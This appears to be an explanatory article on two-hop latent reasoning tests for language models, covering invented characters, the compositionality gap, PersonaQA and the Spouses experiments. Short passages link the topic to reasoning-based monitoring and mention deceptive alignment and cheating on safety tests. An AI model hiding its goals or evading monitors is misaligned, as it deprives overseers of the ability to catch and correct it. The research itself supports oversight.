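# Multi-Hop Persona Question Answering: Testing Whether Language Models Combine the Facts They Have Learned About Characters

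## How a multi-hop persona question is built and scored

Multi-hop persona question answering tests whether a language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can combine facts it learned separately. A researcher teaches the model facts about a set of characters, usually invented ones, and then asks a question that no single one of those facts answers. No standard benchmark goes by this name. Research groups have built their own versions with different characters and relations, but the designs are much the same.

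In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several models about the characters of a made-up saga, "Spouses". Two of the facts were that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, a city in the saga. They then asked the models in which city Russ's spouse was born. Barring a lucky guess, a model can only reach the answer, Showing, by combining the two facts.

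Each fact that the answer depends on is a hop. "Who is Russ married to?" is a one-hop question because the answer depends on one stored fact. The question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse takes two hops, first from Russ to Hay, then from Hay to Hay's birthplace, Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. In other tests, the bridge entity is a country, a year or a company. A few experiments use longer chains, but most work stays at two hops because models already have trouble with those. Russ and Hay are personas, or characters, whom the training text describes through attributes such as a birthplace or an employer, and through relations such as a spouse or a friend.

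A model can answer directly with "Showing", or it can first write out a chain of thought, such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." The chain of thought makes the question much easier, because once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer the one-hop question of where Hay was born. To answer directly, the model has to identify Hay and recall Hay's birthplace without writing the name, in its internal computation between reading the question and producing the first word of the reply. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Evans (2026) shows the same contrast with real people in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, a model may reply "Camilo José Cela" at once, or it may first write that she was born in 1989.

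Some researchers want to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning, which works only if a model has to write down the steps it relies on. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions because they are about the simplest case. A model that cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps would probably also have to write out a long harmful plan, where a monitor could catch it. They caution that trivia about spouses and birthplaces is only a proxy, and that the facts a model would need to cheat on a safety test might be in its prompt, where they are easier to combine. To evaluate monitoring itself, they recommend tests in which a model attempts a whole task while a second model reads its reasoning.

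### The recipe, worked with four people

With real people, nobody can be sure what the model has already read. Some web page may directly name the laureate for Taylor Swift's birth year, and Evans concedes that one often cannot tell reasoning from memory in such cases. The experiment therefore uses invented characters and synthetic facts, which the model can only have learned from the experiment's own training data. The example world below is small enough to check by eye.

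| Person | Closest friend | Birthplace | Friend's birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirel | Tovan | Bergen | Quito |
| Tovan | Jessa | Quito | Perth |
| Jessa | Okke | Perth | Lagos |
| Okke | Mirel | Lagos | Bergen |

The second and third columns hold the eight facts the model will learn. The last column holds the answers to four two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Mirel's closest friend born?" The training text must never state these answers.

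1. Invent the people and their relations. Everyone here has exactly one closest friend and one birthplace, so each question has one right answer, and a random draw assigns the birthplaces without regard to anything else about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this for 100,000 people. They drew each birth date from 67,200 possibilities and most other attributes from lists of 100 to 1,000 options. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, took over that design and gave each person one friend and one enemy, which is what makes two-hop questions possible.

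2. Write each fact in many wordings: "Tovan was born in Quito", "Quito is the city where Tovan came into the world", and so on. A model that has seen only one sentence about Tovan may learn to finish that sentence and be unable to do anything else with it. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography per person and brought in questions only afterwards, accuracy could be as low as 0%, and neither larger models nor longer training cured it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, met the same problem with descriptions of invented chatbots: accuracy was about 0% without rewordings, and rose well above an untrained model's 2% once a tenth of the training items were rewordings. Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings per item. At that rate the four-person world needs 240 training sentences.

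3. Keep the two facts of a chain in separate documents, a document being a stretch of text that the model sees in one piece during training. One document can state that Mirel's closest friend is Tovan and another that Tovan was born in Quito, but none may contain both. If one did, the model could learn that "Quito" tends to follow "Mirel" and never need Tovan.

4. Train the model. Some groups fine-tune, meaning that they take a finished model and train it a little further on the new facts; Balesni and colleagues did this with models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Others pretrain a small model from scratch on nothing but the invented world, as Karmim and colleagues did, which costs more realism but gives full control over what the model has read. Many designs also put some solved two-hop questions into the training data, to teach the model what such a question wants. Those have to concern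 other people than the test does. If the training data include the answers for Mirel and Tovan, only Jessa and Okke are left to test on.

5. Ask every one-hop question. There are eight here, and the model should get them all. The questions should run in the same direction as the chain, from Mirel to Tovan and from Tovan to Quito, because models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot produce it in the other (researchers call this the reversal curse).

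6. Ask each two-hop question twice, once with the instruction to reason step by step and once with the instruction to give the answer and no other text. Balesni and colleagues put 20 solved examples in front of each question and set the model to give its most probable reply every time. For direct answers from the models whose weights are public, they also blocked every word that was not a possible answer. If a reply contained the right city, they checked that it did not contain the bridge entity too, since a model that writes "Tovan, Quito" has reasoned on the page.

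7. Compare the direct answers with chance level, the score of a model that picks answers without using the facts.

The step-by-step version in the sixth step is a control that isolates the ability to combine facts without writing out the reasoning. Suppose the model answers "Quito" after writing out its steps but "Perth" when it has to answer at once. It understood the question and can retrieve both facts, but it failed to combine them without writing out the steps.

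### What score to expect

Suppose a model recalls each single fact 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It then recalls both facts of a chain in 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of cases, so a model that combined them perfectly would score about 94% on the two-hop questions. The independence assumption matters little at this level of recall, because the expected score would be 97% if the errors coincided as often as possible and exactly 94% if they never did. It matters much more when recall is weaker. At 70% per fact, the expected score could be anywhere between 40% and 70%. This is one reason experimenters train until recall of the single facts is almost perfect.

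A model that guesses at random scores one divided by the number of possible answers, which is 25% with four cities, 1% with a hundred, and 0.1% with a thousand. For people who never appeared in a combined fact in the training text, Karmim and colleagues measured 97% on one-hop questions and about 1% on two-hop questions, far below the expected 94%.

Scores are harder to interpret when there are only a few characters, because a model can guess well without combining facts. In the table above, nobody shares a birthplace with their closest friend, so a model that had learned this pattern could rule out Bergen for Mirel and guess among the other three cities, for a score of 33%. If two of the four friends came from Quito, a model that always answered "Quito" would score 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used the most common answer as their baseline. This baseline was high for the city where a person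 works, because many of the companies in their list have their headquarters in New York.

Accuracy also doesn't measure partial progress. Suppose a model gives Perth a probability of 45% and the right answer, Quito, 35%. It answers Perth and scores zero, although it has clearly learned something. Researchers who can see the probabilities use the loss instead, where lower is better. For a one-word answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Here the loss is −ln 0.35, about 1.05, while a model that gave four cities equal probability would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

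Balesni and colleagues compared the model's loss on the correct answers with a baseline, its loss when the same answers were randomly shuffled among the questions. If the two losses are equal, the model's answer about Mirel's friend contains no information specific to that friend. Shuffling doesn't change how often each city appears, so a model cannot beat the baseline by learning which cities are common.

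### The compositionality gap

A raw two-hop score mixes two things, how many facts a model knows and how well it combines them. The compositionality gap separates them by looking only at the chains whose parts the model knows:

gap = W / K

K is the number of two-hop questions for which the model answers both one-hop parts correctly, and W is the number of those K questions that it gets wrong. A model that answers all eight one-hop questions about the four friends correctly, but only one of the four two-hop questions, has K = 4 and W = 3, a gap (W/K) of 75%. If it had not learned that Okke was born in Lagos, the question about Jessa's friend would not count and K would be 3. Guessing among four cities would also produce a 75% gap on average, so a gap means little without the number of possible answers.

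*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used 20 two-hop chains about well-known things, such as the country of the Eiffel Tower and that country's capital. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly. It answered 12 of the combined questions correctly in one phrasing and 14 in another, so its gap was 40% in the first and 30% in the second. Gemma-3-1B also answered every single-hop question correctly. It got 11 combined questions right in each phrasing but only 9 right in both, so some of its successes depended on the wording. The typical mistake was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

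Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, a 2022 preprint published in 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Their celebrity set has 8,693 questions in 17 categories. In 14 categories the bridge entity is a country, and the question asks for a fact such as its capital, currency or telephone code. In the other three it is a year, and the question asks for that year's Nobel laureate in literature, US president or Masters golf champion.

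The paper became well known for finding that the gap did not shrink as models grew. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes the gap as considerable in all the models tested, and Karmim and colleagues say the largest had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models could still answer more two-hop questions. For example, a small model might know both parts of 20 chains in a hundred, and a large one both parts of 60. If the gap is 40% for each, the small model combines 12 correctly and the large one 36, and the whole increase comes from knowing more facts.

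Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) later found, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, that the gap in Meta's Llama 3 models fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, although most of the drop came at the smaller sizes and the step from 70 to 405 billion brought no improvement. This does not directly contradict the result from Press and colleagues, who used full questions, because Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare input–output pairs and a mixture of tasks that included arithmetic and translation. But the newer results suggest that the earlier finding, that the gap does not shrink with size, may be specific to GPT-3 and those questions, and that it is risky to extend it to language models in general.

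### How a model can look better than it is

A shortcut is a way to the right answer that does not pass through the bridge entity. The most common kind is a direct association between the person in the question and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of Scarlett Johansson and the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of her birth. Her name may have appeared next to the answer, "United States", thousands of times in a model's training text, so the model could answer correctly without using her birth year, 1984. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for each pair of celebrity and answer in the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues. The pair occurred together at least once for 85% of the questions overall and for all of the questions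 about capitals.

Seeing a pair once in a huge collection does not prove that a model used the association, so 85% is the share of questions that it might have answered by a shortcut. If GPT-3 got some of its correct answers this way, its true gap was larger than the measured one, so the main finding of Press and colleagues still holds.

Inventing the people and keeping their facts in separate documents prevents this shortcut. Nobody had written about Mirel before, and no training document mentions both her and Quito. For real people, researchers can only filter the questions. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose person and answer appeared in the same one. They also built a comparison set with the same kinds of question but none of the safeguards, and the average score across models was about three times as high on that set.

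A model can guess some answers from the question alone. The University of Washington's name suggests that it is in the United States, and a model that has read about Italians would probably guess "Italy" for a character called Giovanni Rossi. Couples often come from the same town, so with realistic data a model could answer questions about a spouse's birthplace by naming the person's own. Similarly, the right answer to the Olympics question happens to be Scarlett Johansson's own country of birth. The independent random draw in the first step of the recipe removes all such regularities, as long as the experimenter doesn't try to make the world lifelike.

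A model can also be right by guessing a frequent answer. If it does not know the host country, it can say "United States" and will often be right. Drawing the attributes evenly from a long list makes such guesses less successful, and comparing the score with chance or with shuffled answers shows how much they still contribute. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) added a test for individual questions in *Hopping Too Late*. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", to which the answer is Yoko Ono. They first gave each model the question without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and then without the relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model still answered Yoko Ono, they dropped the question for that model. This removed between 10% and 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The same test works for Mirel. If a model answers "Quito" when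 asked only where the closest friend was born, then giving the same answer about Mirel's closest friend does not show that it combined the facts about her.

The test procedure can introduce two further leaks. A model that saw the combined fact in training can recite it, so the solved examples and the test questions must be about different people. A model can also include its reasoning in the reply. Yang and colleagues discarded answers such as "1984, United States", which reveal the bridge entity, along with replies that listed several candidates.

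### How a model can look worse than it is

Unclear questions are the most obvious cause of false failures. "Where is Mirel's closest friend from?" could mean where the friend was born or where the friend lives now. A question about somebody's child has several right answers if there are several children, and Yang and colleagues left out such relations. Strict scoring also causes errors. Allen-Zhu and Li count only an exact match with the expected answer, which is harmless when the experimenter invented every name but can mark correct answers wrong when real places go by several names. Using only relations with exactly one value prevents most of these problems, and asking each question in more than one wording helps with some of the rest. In the 20 chains above, rephrasing alone raised or lowered a small model's number of successes by one or two. The step-by-step run also helps, because a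 model that has misread the question will usually get it wrong when it writes out the steps too.

This method can make a model seem unable to combine facts when it can, and none of its steps guards against that. The fine-tuning uses a few hundred invented couples, whereas models normally learn about people from many kinds of text over months of training. Balesni and colleagues warn that a failure may result from these conditions, so it doesn't show whether the model could combine facts it learned normally. The only remedy is to vary the training and see whether the failure persists.

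The last fault, and the hardest to spot, is that a model may answer a one-hop question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. If it then misses the two-hop question, it seems to have failed at combining facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, measured how often this happens in questions about historical dates. They required the model to answer each sub-question correctly on its own, and counted a fact as known only if the model also gave the right answer under every one of several rewordings. Adding the rewordings excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that the sub-question check alone would have accepted. With only the sub-question check, failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

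That distortion could account for a good part of a 30% gap, but not for a drop from an expected 94% to 1%. Models also still failed on facts that had passed both checks. On the shortest questions, which asked a model to put two events in order, three models that knew the single facts almost equally well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. Each percentage is based on only 17 to 25 questions. Guessing the order of two events would fail half the time, so the weakest model did about as well as if it had guessed without using the dates it knew.

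## PersonaQA: what it means for a model to know a fact about a character

A wrong answer to a two-hop question counts as a failure to combine facts only if the model knows both of them, so the result depends on the experimenter's criterion for knowing a fact. PersonaQA, a dataset of single facts about invented people, is useful for examining such criteria. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) built it for *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which examines methods that use a second model to describe in plain English a first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To tell whether a description came from the first model or from the second model's general knowledge, they needed facts that only the first had learned.

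Li and colleagues made up 72 personas, each with a name and six attributes: a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, write 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each persona. They then fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters on these texts, which numbered about 36,000 and averaged 375 tokens (words or pieces of words).

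### Three versions of the same people

In the original version, each character's attributes suit their name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and Kashmiri chai, and his favourite sport is cricket. A model could guess much of this without reading the biographies.

PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes among them, so a name can be misleading. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France (or China, in another passage of the paper) and likes asado, pisco sours and skiing. A model can still benefit from knowing which answers are common, because shuffling doesn't change how often each country or sport occurs. PersonaQA-Fantasy removes this help too by inventing both the names and the attributes. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

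To see how many of the questions a model could answer by guessing, Li and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model that had read none of the texts. They also checked how well a model recalled the Fantasy facts after training.

| Attribute | Original, untrained | Shuffled, untrained | Fantasy, untrained | Fantasy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36% | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Food | 13% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
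| Drink | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Music genre | 9% | 2% | 0% | 92% |
| Sport | 22% | 3% | 0% | 68% |
| Board game | 11% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The untrained scores probably understate how well a model can guess, since the right answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and the model's responses were often too wordy for that. Another of their experiments shows the influence of a name more clearly. They trained a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations, and then applied it to a model that had learned the shuffled facts. This second model gave the shuffled country for 3% of the personas and the original one for 94%, still placing people like Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan.

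Even after shuffling, some attributes are easier to guess than others. Li and colleagues also gave an untrained model many attempts at each shuffled question, one for every layer of the network, and accepted the answer if any attempt was right. Its accuracy was 19% for both sports and board games but 0% for food and drink, presumably because there are fewer well-known sports than dishes.

The recall scores in the last column show that the model learned something, which is all Li and colleagues needed. They are low for testing whether a model combines facts, which requires almost perfect recall, and an average can hide the weakest attributes. In a larger Fantasy set, with 200 personas and at most ten options per attribute, recall was 97% for sport and 91% for food but only 20% for country. The average over all six attributes was 74%, yet the model would usually have failed the first hop of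 any two-hop question that went through the country.

### The same fact, asked in two ways

The original dataset is not public, so Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built their own version for *Activation Oracles* with guidance from the original creators. It has 100 personas and 500 texts about each. They used only the shuffled version, which prevents models from guessing a persona's attributes from demographics but still uses countries, dishes and sports that models already have words for. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.3 70B on it.

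All three models scored above 80% on open-ended questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" Their accuracy fell to about 55% on yes/no questions about the same facts, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where "yes" was correct about half the time and chance level was 50%.

The drop is larger than it may look. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, answers correctly whenever it knows the fact, and tosses a coin otherwise. Its expected score on yes/no questions is

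k + (1 − k)/2

At k = 0.8 this comes to 90%, whereas 55% corresponds to k = 0.1. The open-ended questions therefore suggest that the model knows at least eight facts in ten, compared with one in ten for the yes/no questions.

Karvonen and colleagues call this knowledge brittle and suspect that the models' activations may not represent it robustly. Another possible explanation is a habit of answering "No", which scores 50% on a balanced set whatever the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports this habit in Qwen models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one task, such a model was right 50% of the time, but ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" would have placed a case where the answer was yes above one where it was no 83% of the time. Those models were not persona-trained,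 so this is only a candidate explanation for the 55%. It would be easy to test by comparing the probabilities of the two words instead of counting answers.

Another possibility is that a yes/no question already requires a small combination, because the model has to recall Maria Silva's sport and compare it with hockey before writing its first word. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could state a person's birth date but had great difficulty saying whether the birth month was even, unless they wrote the month down first. If the same thing happened here, the 55% is an example of the failure that two-hop tests look for, in which the model has the fact but can't use it without writing it down. One finding from Karvonen and colleagues fits this explanation. For the Llama and Qwen models, a separate model that read the activations produced by a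 sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" did better on the yes/no questions than the persona-trained model itself, so at least some of the information was there and the persona-trained model didn't use it. Having the models name the sport before they answer yes or no would test this directly.

Whichever explanation is right, the experimenter has only shown that the model knows each fact when asked the kind of question used in the test. This matters for two-hop tests because a two-hop question is also a new format. The step-by-step control doesn't solve this problem, because a model that writes "Maria Silva is from Italy" on its way to the answer is using the kind of sentence it saw in training. Its success shows that it can retrieve the country in that format, but not that it can do so in others. A better check would include one-hop questions in formats that differ from the training text as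 much as the two-hop question does.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also know a fact in one direction but not the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed Abyssal Melodies. The models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

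This is probably because training adjusts a model to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with Hawthorne teaches the model to get from Hawthorne to the melodies, but not from the melodies to Hawthorne. The models have no trouble reversing the statement when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stored rather than in the logic.

The four friends from the worked example show how this can look like a failure to combine facts. Suppose the training text says that Mirel's closest friend is Tovan and that Mirel was born in Bergen, and the test asks, "Where was the person whose closest friend is Tovan born?" The bridge entity is now Mirel. The model may correctly answer both "Who is Mirel's closest friend?" and "Where was Mirel born?" The compositionality gap then treats both facts as known and counts a wrong answer to the test question as a failure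 to combine them. But the model never learned to get from Tovan to Mirel. The step-by-step run exposes this, because a model that lacks the reverse fact can't write "Mirel" either. If the model fails both with and without written steps, the experimenter should suspect a missing fact before a failure to combine.

PersonaQA's training text also favours one direction, from name to attribute. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, every training example opens with the persona's name, followed by the biography. This order matches questions about which sport a persona likes, but not questions about who likes a particular sport. Some sentences in the biographies may still mention an attribute before repeating the name.

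### Facts stored but out of reach

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to study the models that had failed on questions after seeing a single biography per person. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations at a given point in the text. In these models, a probe could not predict the employer from the activations at the person's name. It succeeded only after the model had processed the words just before the employer in the biography, which means the models had tied the fact to the wording rather than to the person.

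When the training data contained several wordings of a biography, with the sentences in varying order, the probe could read the attributes at the name itself. If some people had many biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about others who had only one.

To answer a two-hop question, a model must be able to recall the fact from the character's name. The question "Where was Mirel's closest friend born?" does not resemble the words that preceded "Quito" in the biography of Tovan, the friend, and Tovan's name is represented only inside the model, if at all. A model that stored the birthplace as the end of a familiar sentence will fail. It may still pass a one-hop check that repeats the beginning of that sentence, and the experimenter will then record the fact as known. The check should therefore use wording that does not occur in the training text.

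With 500 texts per persona, PersonaQA should avoid this problem, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues trained probes on the larger Fantasy set, using the activations at the end of "My name is [persona's name]". On personas held out from training, the probes averaged about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten options. The models may not have firmly associated the attributes with the names, or the 160 personas used to train the probes may have been too few. In that second case, the result would be weak evidence of how much the models had stored.

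### From a record to a two-hop question

PersonaQA contains only one-hop questions, and there seems to be no published extension that chains its facts. Bauer and colleagues include it among the eleven tasks of a benchmark for reading activations, again without combining facts. The following question is therefore an illustration: "What is the capital of the country that Mohammad Aziz comes from?" The first hop is the country in his record, and the bridge entity. The second hop is its capital, which the model already knows from its original training. In the shuffled version, where he comes from France, different answers point to different routes:

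| Answer | Most likely route |
|---|---|
| Paris | The model recalled France and then its capital |
| France | It reached the bridge entity and stopped |
| Islamabad | It guessed the country from his name |
| Another capital | It recalled the wrong country or guessed |

In the original version, Islamabad is both the right answer and the obvious guess, so a correct reply doesn't show that the model used the record. In the Fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria, and the dataset gives Veloria no capital. An experimenter could invent one and teach it to the model, but that would be a different test, with two synthetic facts instead of one. Of the three versions as they stand, only the shuffled one can test whether a model combines what it learned about a persona with what it knew before.

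Even then, the experimenter would have to search the training biographies for capitals and remove any biography that names the right one. The biographies are free prose, and a language model writing about a man from France may well mention Paris. His name and the answer would then occur in the same document, which is the shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude for celebrities.

The shuffle moves every value to a different person, but someone can still end up with the same value because several people may share it. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, shuffling changes Ahmed Hassan's country from Egypt to Italy, but his favourite music is still Arabic pop. The experimenter should check for people whose country stayed the same and leave them out of the test. For the rest, a model that recalls 80% of the countries, knows all the capitals and always combines the two facts would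 score about 80%. The experimenter should measure recall of the countries separately rather than assume 80%, since recall was only 20% in the larger Fantasy set.

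## The Spouses characters: two invented facts that models fail to combine

Recall of single facts was patchy on PersonaQA but almost perfect in the Spouses experiment by Balesni and colleagues. Their data consist of 693 triplets, each containing a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. The researchers chose these odd names because Llama 3, one of the models they trained, treats each as a single token. The loss on an answer is therefore the loss on a single prediction, which makes it easy to compare.

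For 450 of the triplets, the training data contain the two single facts and also the solved two-hop question, once with written steps and once with a direct answer. For the other 243 triplets, the data contain only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Every item comes in 30 wordings, which gives these numbers of training pairs (a question and its answer):

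| Triplets | One-hop items | Two-hop items | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 with solved two-hop questions | 2 | 2 | 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 |
| 243 without them | 2 | 0 | 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580 |
| All 693 | | | 68,580 |

Balesni and colleagues trained four models on these pairs: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

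### Direct answers at chance level

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance, and Llama's accuracy averaged 0% over three training runs. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse with written steps than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be the cause.

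The check on the single facts was lenient because it used the same questions as the training data, so a model could pass it by completing an exchange it had seen in training. The answers with written steps are better evidence that the models could use the facts, because the models had to produce both facts in reply to a question they had never seen.

A score of 0% doesn't show how completely a model failed. If the 243 test triplets all had different cities, a model that had learned nothing and guessed would be right about once in 243 questions. A model that had learned a good deal might also score close to zero if it always ranked some wrong city slightly above the right one.

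The loss is the stronger evidence because it would reveal such partial knowledge. Balesni and colleagues could compute it for Llama and Qwen, but not for the two OpenAI models. For both Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct answers was nearly identical to the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The models' predictions therefore contained practically no information about which city went with which person's spouse. This held throughout training, with no gradual improvement that somewhat longer training might have completed. However, the loss only measures the output, so it would look the same if a model had identified Hay internally but failed to use the name.

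In an appendix, Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama with parts of the data removed. One version left out the solved questions with written steps, and another left out all the two-hop questions. Recall of the single facts stayed about the same, and direct answers were at chance level in every version. The model evidently learned nothing from the 13,500 pairs with direct answers (450 × 30) that it could apply to other couples. It probably memorised the 450 answers instead.

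The one large effect of removing the examples with written steps was that the model became much worse at answering with written steps. So the step-by-step control succeeded partly because the model had practiced on questions of exactly this form. A model trained only on the single facts had all the knowledge it needed but often failed to use it, even when writing out its steps.

### Storing the facts in the right order

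Balesni and colleagues then tried to make the facts easier to combine by controlling where in the network the model stores each one. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. To predict a token, it runs through them once, in order, so an earlier layer can't use information retrieved in a later one. Previous research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers.

To answer the question about Russ's spouse in a single pass, the model has to look up Hay first and then use Hay to look up Showing. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model has already passed layer 10 by the time it finds Hay, so it can't look up Showing. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because, once the model has written "Hay", it starts again at the first layer with the name as input.

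If the facts were stored in random layers, the marriage would come before the birthplace for about half of the couples, and a model with no other difficulty would answer about 50% of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since a model may store a fact in more than one place. For example, with two copies of each fact at random depths, the model would fail only if both copies of the birthplace came before both copies of the marriage, which happens one time in six.

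The actual score was nowhere near 50%, so a random order can't explain the failure on its own. A systematic order could. All the marriages have the same form, as do all the birthplaces, and fine-tuning might have put every birthplace in an earlier layer than every marriage. To exclude this, the researchers trained Llama in three stages:

1. They taught it the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12 and keeping the other layers fixed.
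2. They taught it the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24.
3. They trained it on the solved two-hop questions with all layers free to change.

A model trained on one kind of data at a time tends to forget what it learned earlier, so the researchers ran the sequence twice. As a control, they trained another copy in the same stages but let every layer change throughout.

The model still couldn't answer directly. Its loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance level. Training in stages also reduced its recall of the single facts and its accuracy when it wrote out the steps, though both remained above zero. This makes the staged experiment a weaker test than the main one, but the loss of recall would have to be severe to hide an ability to combine the facts. If the model knew both facts for only a quarter of the couples and could combine them, it would score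 about 25%.

The facts also may not have stayed in the layers where the researchers put them, since the third stage could change every layer. Still, the result shows that training the right layers on the facts in the right order isn't enough to make the model combine them.

### Training the model to represent the bridge entity

The second intervention addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which rewards only the final answer. A model that says "Showing" gets the same credit whether it went through Hay or memorised the pairing of Russ and Showing. When a model writes out its steps, training can correct each of them. Balesni and colleagues wanted a similar correction for the unwritten step, so they added a second term to the loss:

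L = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss on the text. L_aux is low when the model represents the bridge entity at a chosen place in the text, and c sets the weight of L_aux. For the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", that place is the word "spouse", where the description of Hay ("Russ's spouse") ends. The researchers tried several layers and chose the output of layer 10. They call the model's internal state at that word and layer h, and they used two versions of L_aux.

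The "logit lens" version sends h straight to the model's output stage, as if layer 10 were the last layer, and reads off the probability of each token. The added term is

L_aux = −ln p(Hay | h)

This is zero if the model is already certain at layer 10 that the next word should be "Hay". The best setting for c was 0.01.

The "embed lens" version compares h with E(Hay), the list of numbers that the model uses to represent the word "Hay" when it first reads it:

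L_aux = −cos(h, E(Hay))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Here the best c was 0.1.

Neither version raised the accuracy of direct answers. On the training questions the added loss reached zero, so the model had learned to represent the right spouse at layer 10 for the couples it practised on. It did not do so on the test questions, where the logit-lens loss was around 10 (a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name) and the cosine was around 0.2. Balesni and colleagues describe both values as close to chance.

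The likely reason is that memorising was easier. With only 450 training couples, the model could learn separately for each one which name to produce after "Russ's spouse" in a two-hop question, so it never had to find a general way to fetch the marriages it had learned from one-hop questions. The embed-lens loss fits this explanation because it showed signs of rapid overfitting, with the model continuing to improve on the training examples but not on new ones. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model that did represent Hay at layer 10 on a new question could then reach Showing.

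Another weakness, according to Balesni and colleagues, is that the added term rewards the model for representing Hay but not for using Hay in a second lookup. They suggest a loss that would also require the final answer to depend on the representation of Hay, but this loss is difficult to compute when training a large model across many processors.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) retested both versions on other data by Balesni and colleagues, which link invented people to real things, such as the bridge where a person works. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B got 17% of direct answers right. The embed lens did no better, and the logit lens reached 22% at best, although the model answered 67% of the questions correctly when Shi named the real thing. In another test, changing the weight of the added loss made little difference.

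Shi argues that both versions train the model towards the wrong target. One pushes it towards a word it is about to output and the other towards a word it has not yet processed, but the second lookup needs the state the model is in after reading the name in a sentence. A loss with that target raised the score to 49%. This result comes from a single preprint, and the method copies a state that the model already has for a real thing. Nobody had written about Hay before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that the same loss would work for the Spouses characters.

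### From "The Two-Hop Curse" to "Lessons"

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published the Spouses results in November 2024, in *The Two-Hop Curse*, where they drew the much broader conclusion that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written steps. They chose the name to match the reversal curse and suggested that the new failure might be just as fundamental. As further support, they tested nine leading models of the time on two-hop questions about real-world facts. Without written steps, the models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories.

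If the claim had held, supervising models by reading their reasoning would have looked more promising. The 2024 version also suggested that a model unable to reason silently would be less likely to cause a loss of control through deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its goals differ from its developers' goals.

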